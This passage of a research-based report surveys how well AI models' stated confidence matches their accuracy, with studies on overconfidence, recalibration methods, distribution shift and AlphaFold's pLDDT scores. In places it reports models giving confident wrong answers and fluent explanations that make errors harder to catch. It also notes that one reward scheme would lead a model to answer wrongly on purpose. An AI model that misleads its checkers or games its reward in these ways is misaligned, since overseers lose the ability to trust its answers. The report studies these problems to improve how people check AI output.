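The researchers used 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro and 1,000 from MMMU-Pro. On MMLU-Pro, each model had to pick an option, justify it in at most 30 words and give a probability from 1% to 100% that it was right. Answers with higher confidence were usually more accurate, but most models' stated probabilities were far from their actual accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated, with an accuracy of 87.3%, while several other models were strongly overconfident.

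All eight models tested on MMMU-Pro were overconfident on average. Claude Sonnet 5's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10.1 points, and its ordinary calibration error was 10.8 points. The most overconfident model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 59.6 points. Since confidence cannot exceed 100%, that model must have got at least 59.6% of the questions wrong.

These gaps may partly reflect the test conditions. On MMLU-Pro, the hosted models could write no more than 320 tokens, too few to work through many hard problems. With a higher limit, some might have scored better, and their confidence might have matched their accuracy more closely. The group also included small, cheap models such as GPT-5.4 nano, which got 41% of the MMLU-Pro questions right, so the worst gaps don't necessarily describe the systems a research organization would choose.

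Even so, the results favor checking the least confident answers first over using a confidence threshold, because checking in that order needs only a useful ranking. With a gap of 59.6 points between stated confidence and accuracy, an organization that took the model's numbers literally would expect errors in a small share of its answers but have them in more than half. Choi and colleagues therefore use confidence only to sort answers into groups, and estimate each group's accuracy from random checks.

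### What post-training does to confidence

Earlier models had looked more promising. Kadavath and colleagues, who introduced P(True) in 2022, found that large language models were mostly well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were suitably formatted. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that GPT-4 was also well calibrated before post-training, the stage in which developers train a text-predicting model to follow instructions and give answers people like. After post-training, its confidence matched its accuracy much less well.

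Both results concern the probabilities a model computes for its possible answers, not a percentage it writes out. Later research extended the finding to written percentages. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which training on human preferences further inflated stated confidence, and in which assistants were often more overconfident than the models they were built from.

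Post-training doesn't necessarily destroy the information in the token probabilities, though. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o factual questions with four options. Its raw probabilities were much too extreme, and the researchers had to divide the scores behind them by 4.1 to bring them into line with its accuracy. With only two options, that would turn 99% into about 75%. After this correction, the calibration error was 4.6 points. The AUROC was 0.90, so the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones well. GPT-4o and three other models also rated their confidence in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", but these ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the token probabilities did.

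This suggests that confidence-based checking should use token probabilities where the developer makes them available, and treat a written percentage as second best. But token probabilities work better for some models than others. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, their AUROC on the same kind of question was only 0.62.

Post-training can also make wrong answers harder for a checker to recognize. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) followed two small models through training and had three other language models judge whether each answer was right, using its accompanying explanation. One of the two models, Tulu 3.1 8B, became far more accurate on GSM8K, but the judges became worse at catching its mistakes. Of the wrong answers they had accepted without an explanation, the judges caught 72% when shown the explanation before preference training, and 60% after it. Zhu and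 colleagues suggest that preference training made the explanations for wrong answers more fluent and so more convincing.

They found something similar across seven models of different sizes. The most accurate models tended to give the least helpful explanations for telling right answers from wrong ones. Rewriting the explanations to express calibrated confidence didn't solve the problem. In a small test with 19 undergraduates, people judged 84% of competition math answers correctly without an explanation and 81% with one. That difference is too small to show that explanations do harm, but it gives no sign that they helped. All the worked examples so far assume that a person who checks a wrong answer will find the error. These results suggest that assumption is optimistic when the person relies on the model's own explanation.

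### Why models make confident errors

One cause is the way people grade models. Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model with a 10% chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". Developers who train and select models for high scores therefore tend to get models that always answer. Humanity's Last Exam creates the same incentive, since Scale publishes calibration errors but ranks models by accuracy.

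Different scoring would make it worthwhile to hold back. Suppose a right answer earns α points, a wrong one costs β and "I don't know" earns γ. If p is the probability of being right, answering is the better choice when:

p > (β + γ) / (α + β)

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) stated such payoffs in the prompt, with α and β at 1 and γ at 0.4, so that a model should answer only when it is more than 70% sure. They also asked for a confidence score and included principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. The models received no further training and no actual points. The test questions came from PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure facts.

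Without these instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions and got 53% of those answers wrong. With them, it answered 56% and got 36% of those wrong. When the researchers then made it guess on the questions it had declined, they found that it had held back 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones. So the model had useful information about its own errors but answered anyway under ordinary prompting.

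Zong and colleagues ranked GPT-5 mini's answers by stated confidence and kept as many from the top as the model had chosen to answer. Of these, 32% were wrong, a slightly lower error rate than when the model decided for itself which questions to answer. For the other two models in the comparison, their own decisions did better than the ranking.

The incentive to guess explains why models answer when they should abstain, but not why they add that they are 95% sure. Zhao and colleagues looked for the source of this stated confidence in two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers selected wrong answers given with high confidence, where swapping in the true answer made the confidence drop sharply. They then traced which parts of the network produced the high rating. A small set of components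 in the middle and later layers carried most of the signal, and these were largely the same across question sets.

A further test with Qwen showed what those components respond to. Asked for the occupation of a man called Henry Feilden, the model had answered "architect". The researchers replaced this with the correct answer, "politician", and in other runs with "political leader", "priest" or "board game". Over many such questions, the internal signal for high confidence, which had averaged about 10 units, fell by a similar amount each time:

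| Replacement for the model's wrong answer | Fall in the confidence signal |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 8.5 |
| The correct answer in other words | 8.2 |
| A plausible wrong answer | 7.7 |
| An unrelated phrase of similar length | 8.7 |

These components therefore raise the model's confidence in whatever it has answered, largely regardless of whether the answer is true. That is close to the worst case for confidence-based checking, because confidence produced this way would be high for right and wrong answers alike. But Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose cases where the true answer lowered the model's confidence. In other cases the true answer raised it, through different components. The finding explains one kind of confident error in small models. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen showed the same pattern, but nobody has yet demonstrated it in the largest systems.

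### Errors that repeat in every sample

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, is a refined way to measure how well repeated samples agree. It treats answers with the same meaning as one answer, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" don't count as a disagreement. In its simplest form:

semantic entropy = −Σ pₘ log₂ pₘ

Here pₘ is the share of samples with meaning m. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia twenty times. If it answers "Canberra" ten times and "Sydney" ten times, the semantic entropy is one bit, and the disagreement shows the user that something is wrong. If it gives the same answer all twenty times, the entropy is zero, whether that answer is "Canberra", which is correct, or "Sydney", which is not.

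Semantic entropy can catch made-up answers that change from sample to sample, but like simpler measures of agreement, it misses a wrong answer that the model repeats in every sample. A team that checked the highest-entropy answers first would reach these repeated errors last, along with the answers the model consistently gets right.

Sampling has advantages when a model's errors vary from one sample to the next. Han and colleagues cite earlier results on SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, in which sampling gave better-calibrated confidence than asking the model for a number. They did not use it on Humanity's Last Exam because it would have taken about 100 times as much computation.

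In 2025, Simhi and colleagues described high-certainty hallucinations, in which a model gives a wrong answer with high certainty even though it answers correctly when the question is worded slightly differently. A model asked twenty times with the wording that triggers the error could give the same wrong answer every time. Rewording the question between samples might expose some of these errors, but it would not expose a wrong answer that the model gives however the question is worded.

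### Evidence of a real internal signal

Kumaran and colleagues offer the best evidence that a model's confidence is more than a habit of speech. They had models answer 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and recorded the confidence in each answer. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to decline to answer. GPT-4o declined mostly where its confidence had been low the first time. Confidence predicted this choice about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or features of its wording did.

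To test whether confidence caused the model to answer or decline, the researchers changed confidence inside Gemma 3 27B. They measured how the model's internal activity differed between high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while it worked on 500 new questions. Gemma declined 66.5% of the questions when they lowered confidence as far as the experiment allowed, and 7% when they raised it. Most of the effect came from shifting confidence toward the real answers and away from declining, rather than from changing how much confidence the model required before it answered.

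Models have an internal signal of confidence and act on it, but that doesn't mean the signal tracks accuracy. When Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma's internal activity just before each answer to predict whether the answer would be right, the AUROC was only 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. As they raised Gemma's confidence from its lowest to its highest level, the share of questions it answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, while accuracy on those questions fell only from 59% to 54%. This small drop suggests that the questions Gemma answered when least confident were not much safer than the rest.

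GPT-4o's choices of which questions to decline were not much better as a guide to its errors. It got 637 of the 1,000 questions right when it had to answer them all. When it could decline, it declined 566 and answered 300 correctly and 134 incorrectly. Declining therefore removed about 229 errors, compared with about 206 if the 566 questions had been drawn at random. The prompt had encouraged caution by stating that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did. A person who took over every declined question would have had to answer more than half of the exam, and GPT-4o would have answered about 60% of those questions correctly.

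## Correcting a model's confidence, and what happens when the tasks change

People can correct a model's confidence if they know which of its past results were right. *ConfTriage* (Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues, 2026) did this for lung nodules, small spots on a chest scan that may be cancer. A language model judges each nodule, and the ones it is unsure about go to a specialist neural network called Certain-Net, which reads the scan images, rather than to a doctor.

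### How ConfTriage corrects confidence

The language model doesn't see the scan. A fixed template puts the nodule's diameter, its location and eight features that radiologists have rated, such as how sharp its margin is, into one sentence. The model reads the sentence and states a probability, c, that the nodule is malignant. ConfTriage converts this probability into log-odds:

ℓ = ln(c / (1 − c))

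A probability of 50% becomes 0, 95% becomes 2.94 and 99% becomes 4.60. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so one can stretch or shift them and still get a valid probability when converting back. Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999, does this with two numbers, A and B:

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Aℓ + B)))

An algorithm chooses A and B so that the corrected probabilities fit a set of labeled nodules as closely as possible. Temperature scaling is a simpler version that omits B and divides the log-odds by a single number, the temperature. A temperature of 2 turns a stated 95% into 81%. With Platt scaling, an A of 0.5 and a B of −1 would turn the same 95% into 62%. Kumaran and colleagues used temperature scaling when they divided GPT-4o's scores by 4.1.

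In the last step, the language model's answer is accepted if the corrected probability of cancer is at least 78% or at most 22%. Otherwise, the case goes to the specialist.

Islam and colleagues tested the system on 955 nodules from a public collection, 528 of which radiologists had judged malignant. They divided the nodules into five groups by patient and corrected the probabilities in each group using labels from another. The correction cut the calibration error from 8.5 points to 4.2 and raised the share of cases the language model settled from 65.5% to 76.5%. The combined system got 86.9% of the nodules right, compared with 83.0% for the best language model alone and 85.1% for the specialist alone.

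The correction avoids the circularity because the labels come from radiologists and cover the model's high-confidence results as well as its low-confidence ones. In the earlier 1,000-result case, the team had checked only low-confidence results. Platt scaling fitted to those checks would have made no correction, and the 2% estimates would have stayed wrong.

The labels in ConfTriage are radiologists' opinions, not biopsy results. The researchers also left out nodules that radiologists had rated as ambiguous, which are probably the ones most in need of referral. And a radiologist had already rated the features of every nodule, so the 76.5% overstates how much human work the system saves.

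The system also still makes errors when the language model is confident. The combined system made about 125 errors. If the specialist erred on the referred nodules at its overall rate of 15%, about 92 of the 125 errors were among the 731 nodules that the language model did not refer, an error rate of about 13%. The true rate may be lower, because the referred nodules were probably harder than average for the specialist.

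Islam and colleagues also calculate that in the worst of the five groups, where the measured error rate was 16.8%, the true rate is at most 25.6% with 95% probability. This guarantee assumes that future nodules resemble the tested ones and that the threshold was fixed in advance, but the researchers chose theirs using predictions for all five groups.

Platt scaling's second number matters most for a model that is usually wrong but claims to be nearly certain, because temperature scaling can move confidence toward 50% but never past it. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma3-1B, a small model, had a calibration error of 69 points on ARC, a set of school science questions. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 26 points and Platt scaling reduced it to 3. But the AUROC for models of this size was close to 0.5.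 After the correction, such a model is much like System A in the first table, with accurate confidence numbers that don't help anyone find the errors.

### Training a model to state its chances

Developers can also train a model to state better numbers in the first place. In ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, the model earns one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, whatever confidence it states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a penalty for inaccurate confidence:

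reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 points and a wrong one loses 0.81. The squared gap between q and y, averaged over many answers, is the Brier score.

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The second term is zero only when q equals p, and the first grows with p. The model therefore gets the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the actual probability that it is right.

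A logarithmic penalty for bad confidence, which is common in statistics, doesn't work this way. An answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn −0.31 on average, even if the model correctly reported 30% confidence. A wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn zero, so the model would do better by getting hard questions wrong on purpose.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so the model would often lack evidence. After ordinary training, the model was 63.0% accurate and had a calibration error of 37 points, the same error it would have if it claimed certainty every time. With the new reward, accuracy was 62.1% and the calibration error was 3 points. The AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69.

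The type of training also matters. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained a smaller Qwen model on seven question sets. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce correct outputs, cut its calibration error from 16.3 points to 3.4 and raised its AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88. Reinforcement learning on the same data, without a reward for calibration, left the error at 13.5 points and the AUROC at 0.81. Xie and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning keeps shifting probability toward whatever earns slightly more reward, until the model is almost certain of everything.

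A threshold is hard to use when few of a model's confidence scores fall in the middle of the range. In one experiment, a model looked up documents whenever its confidence was below a cutoff. The original model had already been through reinforcement learning, and raising the cutoff from 10% to 90% increased its lookups only from 25% to 31% of questions, because few of its scores lay between those cutoffs. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased lookups from 2% to 84%. If the lookups were human checks, only the fine-tuned model would let an organization choose its workload by moving the cutoff.

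In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models directly to balance answering more questions against making fewer errors in those answers. They report better trade-offs than with several other training methods, on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

### Agents that predict their own failure

Confidence is harder to train for an agent, because its success may depend on dozens of steps. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had an agent estimate at every step how likely its whole attempt was to succeed. Training rewarded the agent for estimates close to the outcome. Most of the live tests used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores in which the untrained agent succeeded on about 20% of attempts.

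The calibration error over all steps fell from 42 points to between 5 and 12, depending on the exact reward. As Hathidara points out, much of this drop came from the agent learning that success was rare. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts. OpenAI's o3 had reduced its calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam in much the same way.

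The ranking improved more modestly. Over the first three steps of each attempt, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. To find out what the agent had learned, Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. The AUROC for this comparison showed no clear change, going from 0.61 before training to between 0.59 and 0.66 afterward. The agent had become better at recognizing early which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. In a second simulation, TextWorld, it did get better at telling successful and failed attempts apart during the first few steps, but this improvement disappeared over the full attempt.

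A team that runs an agent five times on one task and has time to read only one attempt would therefore get little help from the agent's confidence scores in choosing which one. The scores would be more useful for deciding which tasks to give to a person from the start.

### Combining several methods for handling uncertainty

Some developers propose running a model's estimates through several mathematical methods at once. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, tested this on 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The court had found a violation in half of them. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 read the facts of each case and scored every paragraph for how strongly it pointed to a violation.

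The pipeline combined these scores using Bayesian odds updating and belief propagation. Bayesian odds updating starts from the share of violations in past cases and adjusts the odds for each paragraph, treating each as independent evidence. Belief propagation makes similar adjustments but gives less weight to paragraphs that overlap. Saka removed another method, Dempster–Shafer combination, after it gave wrong answers with high confidence. A final step called conformal prediction then either committed to a verdict or sent the case to a person.

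With the combination, the share of would-be errors that went to people rose from about 68% to 87%. But the share of cases decided automatically fell from 51–59% to about 21%. The last column of the table shows the number of unreviewed errors divided by the number of automatic decisions.

| System | Cases sent to people | Would-be errors caught | Error rate of automatic decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
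| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 49% | 69% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, combined | 79% | 87% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 41% | 68% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5, combined | 78% | 87% | 20% |

Most of the improvement came from sending more cases to people. Choosing 79% of the cases at random would catch 79% of the errors, so the combination did only about 8 points better than chance. Opus alone did 19 points better than chance, and GPT-5.5 alone did 27. Saka considers the combination safer, and fewer errors escaped, about 4% to 5% of all cases instead of 7%. But people had to read far more cases, and the remaining automatic decisions were less reliable.

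Part of the trouble was that the court had found a violation in 90% of the past cases but only half of the 200 test cases. The odds formula started from that 90%, so it treated any paragraph with a score below 90% as evidence against a violation. In one case about a father's paternity claim, the court had found a violation. Opus gave the nine paragraphs scores from 56% to 97% and put the overall probability of a violation at 70%, but the formula turned the same scores into a probability of 12%.

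Saka then built a version with recalibrated scores and a separate threshold for each verdict. It decided only 14% of cases automatically and got 96.8% of those right. This test covered 1,000 cases and used word frequencies instead of a language model to score the paragraphs. About 90% of the cases were violations, so always answering "violation" would have been right about 90% of the time. For the rarer verdict of no violation, accuracy fell below the promised minimum in 46% of trials, although the method was designed to limit this to 5%.

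### Why a correction may not hold on new cases

A correction reflects how accurate a model was on the cases used to fit the correction. Suppose a team finds that answers with 95% confidence are right 80% of the time, and corrects 95% to 80%. The team then gives the model harder questions, where it still states 95% confidence but only half of its answers are right. The corrected figure will still be 80%. This kind of difference between the cases used to fit or test confidence and the cases where people use it is called distribution shift.

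In general, correcting a model's confidence for new tasks requires checking some of its results on them. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* by imagining two tasks that look identical and on which a model states the same confidence, but is right 25% of the time on one and 75% on the other. Any method that sees only the inputs and the confidence must give the same accuracy estimate for both, so it will be off by at least 25 percentage points on one of them.

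Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers that should contain the right one in, say, 90% of cases. A team takes 99 old cases with known answers and gives each a score that is higher the less probable the model considered the right answer. The 90th lowest score becomes the cutoff. For a new case, the set includes every answer that scores at or below the cutoff. The 90% rate is mathematically guaranteed only if the old and new cases are exchangeable.

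Exchangeable means that every ordering of the 100 cases, old and new, is equally likely. The new case's right answer is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being within the cutoff. If the new case comes from a harder task, its right answer will probably rank higher, and the 90% no longer holds. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that its guarantee, which doesn't depend on the form of the data, also fails under distribution shift.

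Confidence-based checking can violate exchangeability even when the tasks stay the same. If people have checked only low-confidence results, the old cases with known answers are all low-confidence, while the new cases include high-confidence ones.

Even when the guarantee holds, automatic decisions can be wrong much more often than the sets are, because a set that contains both "violation" and "no violation" always includes the right verdict. If 79 of 100 cases get both verdicts, and four of the other 21, which are decided automatically, get the wrong one, the sets contain the right verdict 96% of the time, but 19% of the automatic decisions are wrong.

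### Measurements before and after a shift

In the best-known demonstration of this problem, Ovadia and colleagues (2019) tested image classifiers and other models on data that differed from their training data. Calibration got worse even where the models kept some of their accuracy, according to the summary in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026). In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to predict whether they would know the answer to a question. The models could partly do this on new kinds of task, but their predictions there were poorly calibrated.

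Damani and colleagues' results show the same pattern in newer models. They tested the HotpotQA-trained models on six other question sets, and math-trained models on five sets from other fields. They also trained separate classifiers to predict whether an ordinarily trained model's answers were right.

| Training data and source of confidence | Calibration error, familiar questions | Calibration error, new questions | AUROC, familiar questions | AUROC, new questions |
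|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, ordinary reward | 37 | 46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, calibration reward | 3 | 21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| HotpotQA, separate classifier | 7 | 24 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Math, calibration reward | 10 | 25 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Math, separate classifier | 10 | 33 | 0.78 | 0.55 |

The calibration reward still helped on new questions, but the HotpotQA model's calibration error was seven times as high as on familiar ones. Its ranking of answers worsened much less than its calibration. The math classifier had been one of the best on familiar questions, but it lost nearly all of its ability to rank answers on new ones. Testing it only on math would not have revealed this.

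Much smaller changes can also worsen calibration. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports that putting a decision model's input text into capital letters lowered its accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised its calibration error from 17 points to 26. A correction fitted on the normal text reduced the error to 17 points, while one fitted on the capitalized text reduced it to 12.

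A correction fitted on an old task can also be worse than no correction. Afrin and Shihab had eight small language models state the probability that another model's answers were right, on eight kinds of task ranging from math to summarization. They fitted corrections on one task and applied them to another, in 448 combinations. Platt scaling from the old task made the Brier score worse in 34% of them, and temperature scaling did so in 13%. Platt scaling's extra number helps when the tasks stay the same, but it probably reflects the old task's accuracy and so is wrong for the new one. When they instead fitted a temperature on 16 labeled answers from the new task, the Brier score got worse in 9% of the combinations.

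Each task had only 40 questions, so the individual comparisons are noisy. But a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed the same pattern. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.23 without correction. Platt scaling fitted on old tasks raised it by 0.05 on average, and Platt scaling fitted on 16 new labels lowered it by about the same amount.

Corrections fitted on other tasks can also disrupt a threshold rule. In another of Afrin and Shihab's tests, a system accepted every answer with at least 50% confidence. Platt scaling fitted on the other tasks cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37% and raised the combined penalty for errors and rejected answers by 44%.

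A few labels from the new task can therefore help more than many from the old one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites a study in which 50 labeled examples were enough to restore most of a model's calibration. That method relies on the ranking carrying over to the new task, and often it carries over only partly. In Afrin and Shihab's experiment, a model's AUROC changed by 0.12 on average from one task to another.

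A team also learns little about rare confident errors from so few labels. If 8% of a system's trusted results are wrong, as in the 1,000-result case, a sample of 16 will contain no errors about a quarter of the time. The team can use such a sample to correct confidence that is far too high overall, but not to tell a 2% error rate from an 8% one.

### Research results and late labels

Distribution shift is hard to avoid in research, because new results are supposed to differ from old ones. A laboratory's labeled results come from questions it has already settled, but its AI systems work on questions that are still open, and the model has often been updated since. Labels can also arrive late. If it takes six months to find out whether an experimental result holds up, a correction fitted today is based on results from six months ago, and perhaps from an older model.

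Some results can be labeled quickly, such as proofs in Lean, which a computer can check. But a correction fitted mainly on these labels reflects work that is easy to check, so it may not hold for arguments that only a specialist can assess, where a team most wants the model's confidence to be reliable.

For some research decisions, the only early labels are expert opinions. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models and found two of them near chance and one below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*). With so few pairs, guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is barely distinguishable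 from guessing.

Fitting a correction to labels like these would be difficult because humans match them only about three times in four, so the correction would probably count some of a model's good choices as errors. *TASTE* also measures choices without measuring confidence. But if a model picks the better proposal about half the time however confident it is, Platt scaling will set its confidence to about 50% for every pair, and a research team couldn't use that to decide which of the model's choices to check.

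## Protein structures: confident predictions that experiments contradict

Expert opinions make weak labels, but for protein structures researchers can measure the right answer. A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and measuring that shape can take months or years. AlphaFold, a family of AI models from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence of residues. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* holds more than 260 million predictions. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) puts the number of proteins with measured structures at around 100,000. Researchers will never test most of the predictions experimentally, so biologists depend heavily on the confidence scores that come with them.

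AlphaFold 2, the version behind the database, compares a protein's sequence with those of related proteins. Positions that change together over evolution are often close together in the folded protein. In a 2020 competition on unpublished structures, the model's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (Å), less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 Å). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 Å.

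### What the confidence scores mean

AlphaFold gives each residue a score from 0 to 100 called pLDDT (predicted local distance difference test), which estimates how the residue would score on a test that compares the prediction with a measured structure. The test takes the measured distances from the residue to its neighbors within 15 Å and finds what share of them the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. The test score is the average of the four shares. For example, if a residue has 20 neighbors and the prediction gets 10, 14, 18 and 20 of the distances right at the four tolerances, the shares are 50%, 70%, 90% and 100%, and the score is 77.5.

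pLDDT is AlphaFold's estimate of that score when there is no measured structure to compare with. Strictly, it estimates how accurate a residue's surroundings are, not the chance that they are right, but biologists use it as they would any other confidence score.

Because the test covers only nearby distances, two halves of a protein can both score well even if the model has put them together wrongly. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, the paper that introduced the database, therefore recommends using pLDDT within a single domain, a part of the protein that folds independently. A second score, predicted aligned error, covers the arrangement of domains. It is the expected error, in ångströms, in the position of residue X if the prediction were laid over the true structure so that they matched at residue Y. A low value for two residues in different domains suggests that the model has placed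 the domains correctly.

AlphaFold learns to produce both scores by training on proteins with known structures. It predicts a structure, the training program calculates the errors, and a small part of the network learns to predict those errors from the model's internal values. AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, drugs and other molecules, needed a different procedure. It builds a structure from random noise in many steps but normally trains on one step at a time, which leaves no finished structure to score. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) explains that the developers had the model generate complete structures during training so that it could learn to predict their errors.

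Jumper and colleagues also used confidence to choose some of AlphaFold 2's training data. They used one version of the network to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on these and measured structures together. This made the model considerably more accurate. But nobody had measured the predicted structures, so any confident errors would have entered the training data too.

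### How biologists use the scores

Most users apply a threshold rule. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, set the usual cutoffs. The backbone is generally correct where the score is above 70. Where it is above 90, the side chains (the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone) usually point the right way too. In human proteins, 58% of residues score above 70 and 36% score above 90.

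Biologists also use the scores to choose between predictions. For *The mechanism for polar localization of the type IVa pilus machine*, a study of how bacteria position the machinery they use to move, researchers generated five models, ranked them by both scores and used the top-ranked one. For *Assessing Zymoseptoria tritici Candidate Effectors in the Non‐Host Nicotiana benthamiana*, a study of a fungus that infects wheat, researchers predicted the structures of 32 proteins with AlphaFold 3. For each protein, they took the model with the highest pLDDT and searched databases for proteins of similar shape. If the chosen model is wrong, the search may identify the wrong proteins as relatives.

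Crystallographers are better protected from wrong predictions because they use a predicted structure as a starting point for interpreting new X-ray data, which can reveal errors even where the confidence was high. *AlphaFold two years on* describes software they can use to convert pLDDT into an estimate of how uncertain each position is.

The scores deserve much of this trust. Jumper and colleagues compared them with measurements for 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data. The correlation between a chain's pLDDT and its actual score was 0.76, and the best-fitting line was:

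actual score = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17

At a pLDDT of 90, the average actual score is therefore about 89.

Low scores also help identify disordered regions, the parts of many proteins that have no fixed shape. Earlier research estimated that these regions contain 37% to 50% of the residues in human proteins. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues used low pLDDT to identify disordered residues and got an AUROC of 0.90, competitive with the best specialized program. A biologist who tested the least confident predictions first would therefore spend a lot of time on regions that have no single structure.

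### Testing high-confidence predictions against X-ray data

An X-ray experiment produces a density map, which shows where a protein's electrons are concentrated. Researchers then build and publish a model of the protein that fits the map. Some scientists had suggested that where AlphaFold disagreed with a published model, the published model might be wrong. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues tested this in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (2023), using 102 density maps they had calculated with the help of AlphaFold predictions and without the published models. Any bias in the maps should therefore have favored AlphaFold.

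The published models still fitted the maps much better, with an average correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.56 for the predictions. In a coral enzyme, for example, the published model followed the map closely, while AlphaFold put a stretch of six residues in the wrong place despite a pLDDT above 90.

Terwilliger and colleagues then measured how far each residue's central carbon atom was from its position in the published model. For comparison, they did the same with pairs of measured structures of the same protein in two different kinds of crystal.

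| pLDDT | Share of residues | Median error | Errors over 2 Å |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 86% | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 10% | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 2% | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 2% | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein in two crystals | n/a | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The scores rank the residues correctly, but multiplying the second and fourth columns shows that about two thirds of all errors over 2 Å are in the most trusted group, where pLDDT is above 90. A laboratory that checked only the residues below that cutoff would miss these errors.

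Some of these differences may not be mistakes, because proteins are flexible. Two crystals of the same protein differ by more than 2 Å at 5% of positions, so flexibility could explain up to about half of the 10%. The sample is also unusual. Across all human proteins, 42% of residues have confidence scores below 70, so a much smaller share of the large errors would occur in high-confidence predictions.

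An error of about 1 Å hardly affects a comparison of distantly related proteins, but it can spoil a prediction of how a drug fits. Side chains are especially important for drugs, and among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 7% of side chains clearly contradicted the X-ray data, compared with 2% for pairs of crystals. Errors matter most in the residues that the original researchers had discussed in their papers, and they were just as common there. Of these 733 residues, 53 (7%) had side chains that contradicted the data.

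Predictions can also be slightly stretched or bent, which pLDDT does not measure. The typical error in the distance between two atoms was 0.1 Å for atoms 4 to 8 Å apart and 0.7 Å for atoms around 50 Å apart.

Terwilliger and colleagues found about as many errors as DeepMind's own tests had implied, so these errors don't mean that pLDDT is badly calibrated. But a score above 90 doesn't guarantee that a prediction is correct. The researchers recommend using predictions as hypotheses and confirming the details by experiment, particularly where the protein interacts with something the prediction left out.

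### Proteins that switch between two shapes

Confidence is a worse guide for fold-switching proteins, which change part of their structure in response to a signal such as temperature or contact with another molecule. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, tested 92 of these proteins, each with two measured structures. Both structures of each protein were probably in AlphaFold 2's training data, but more than 280,000 predictions with several AlphaFold versions and methods produced both structures for only 32 of the 92.

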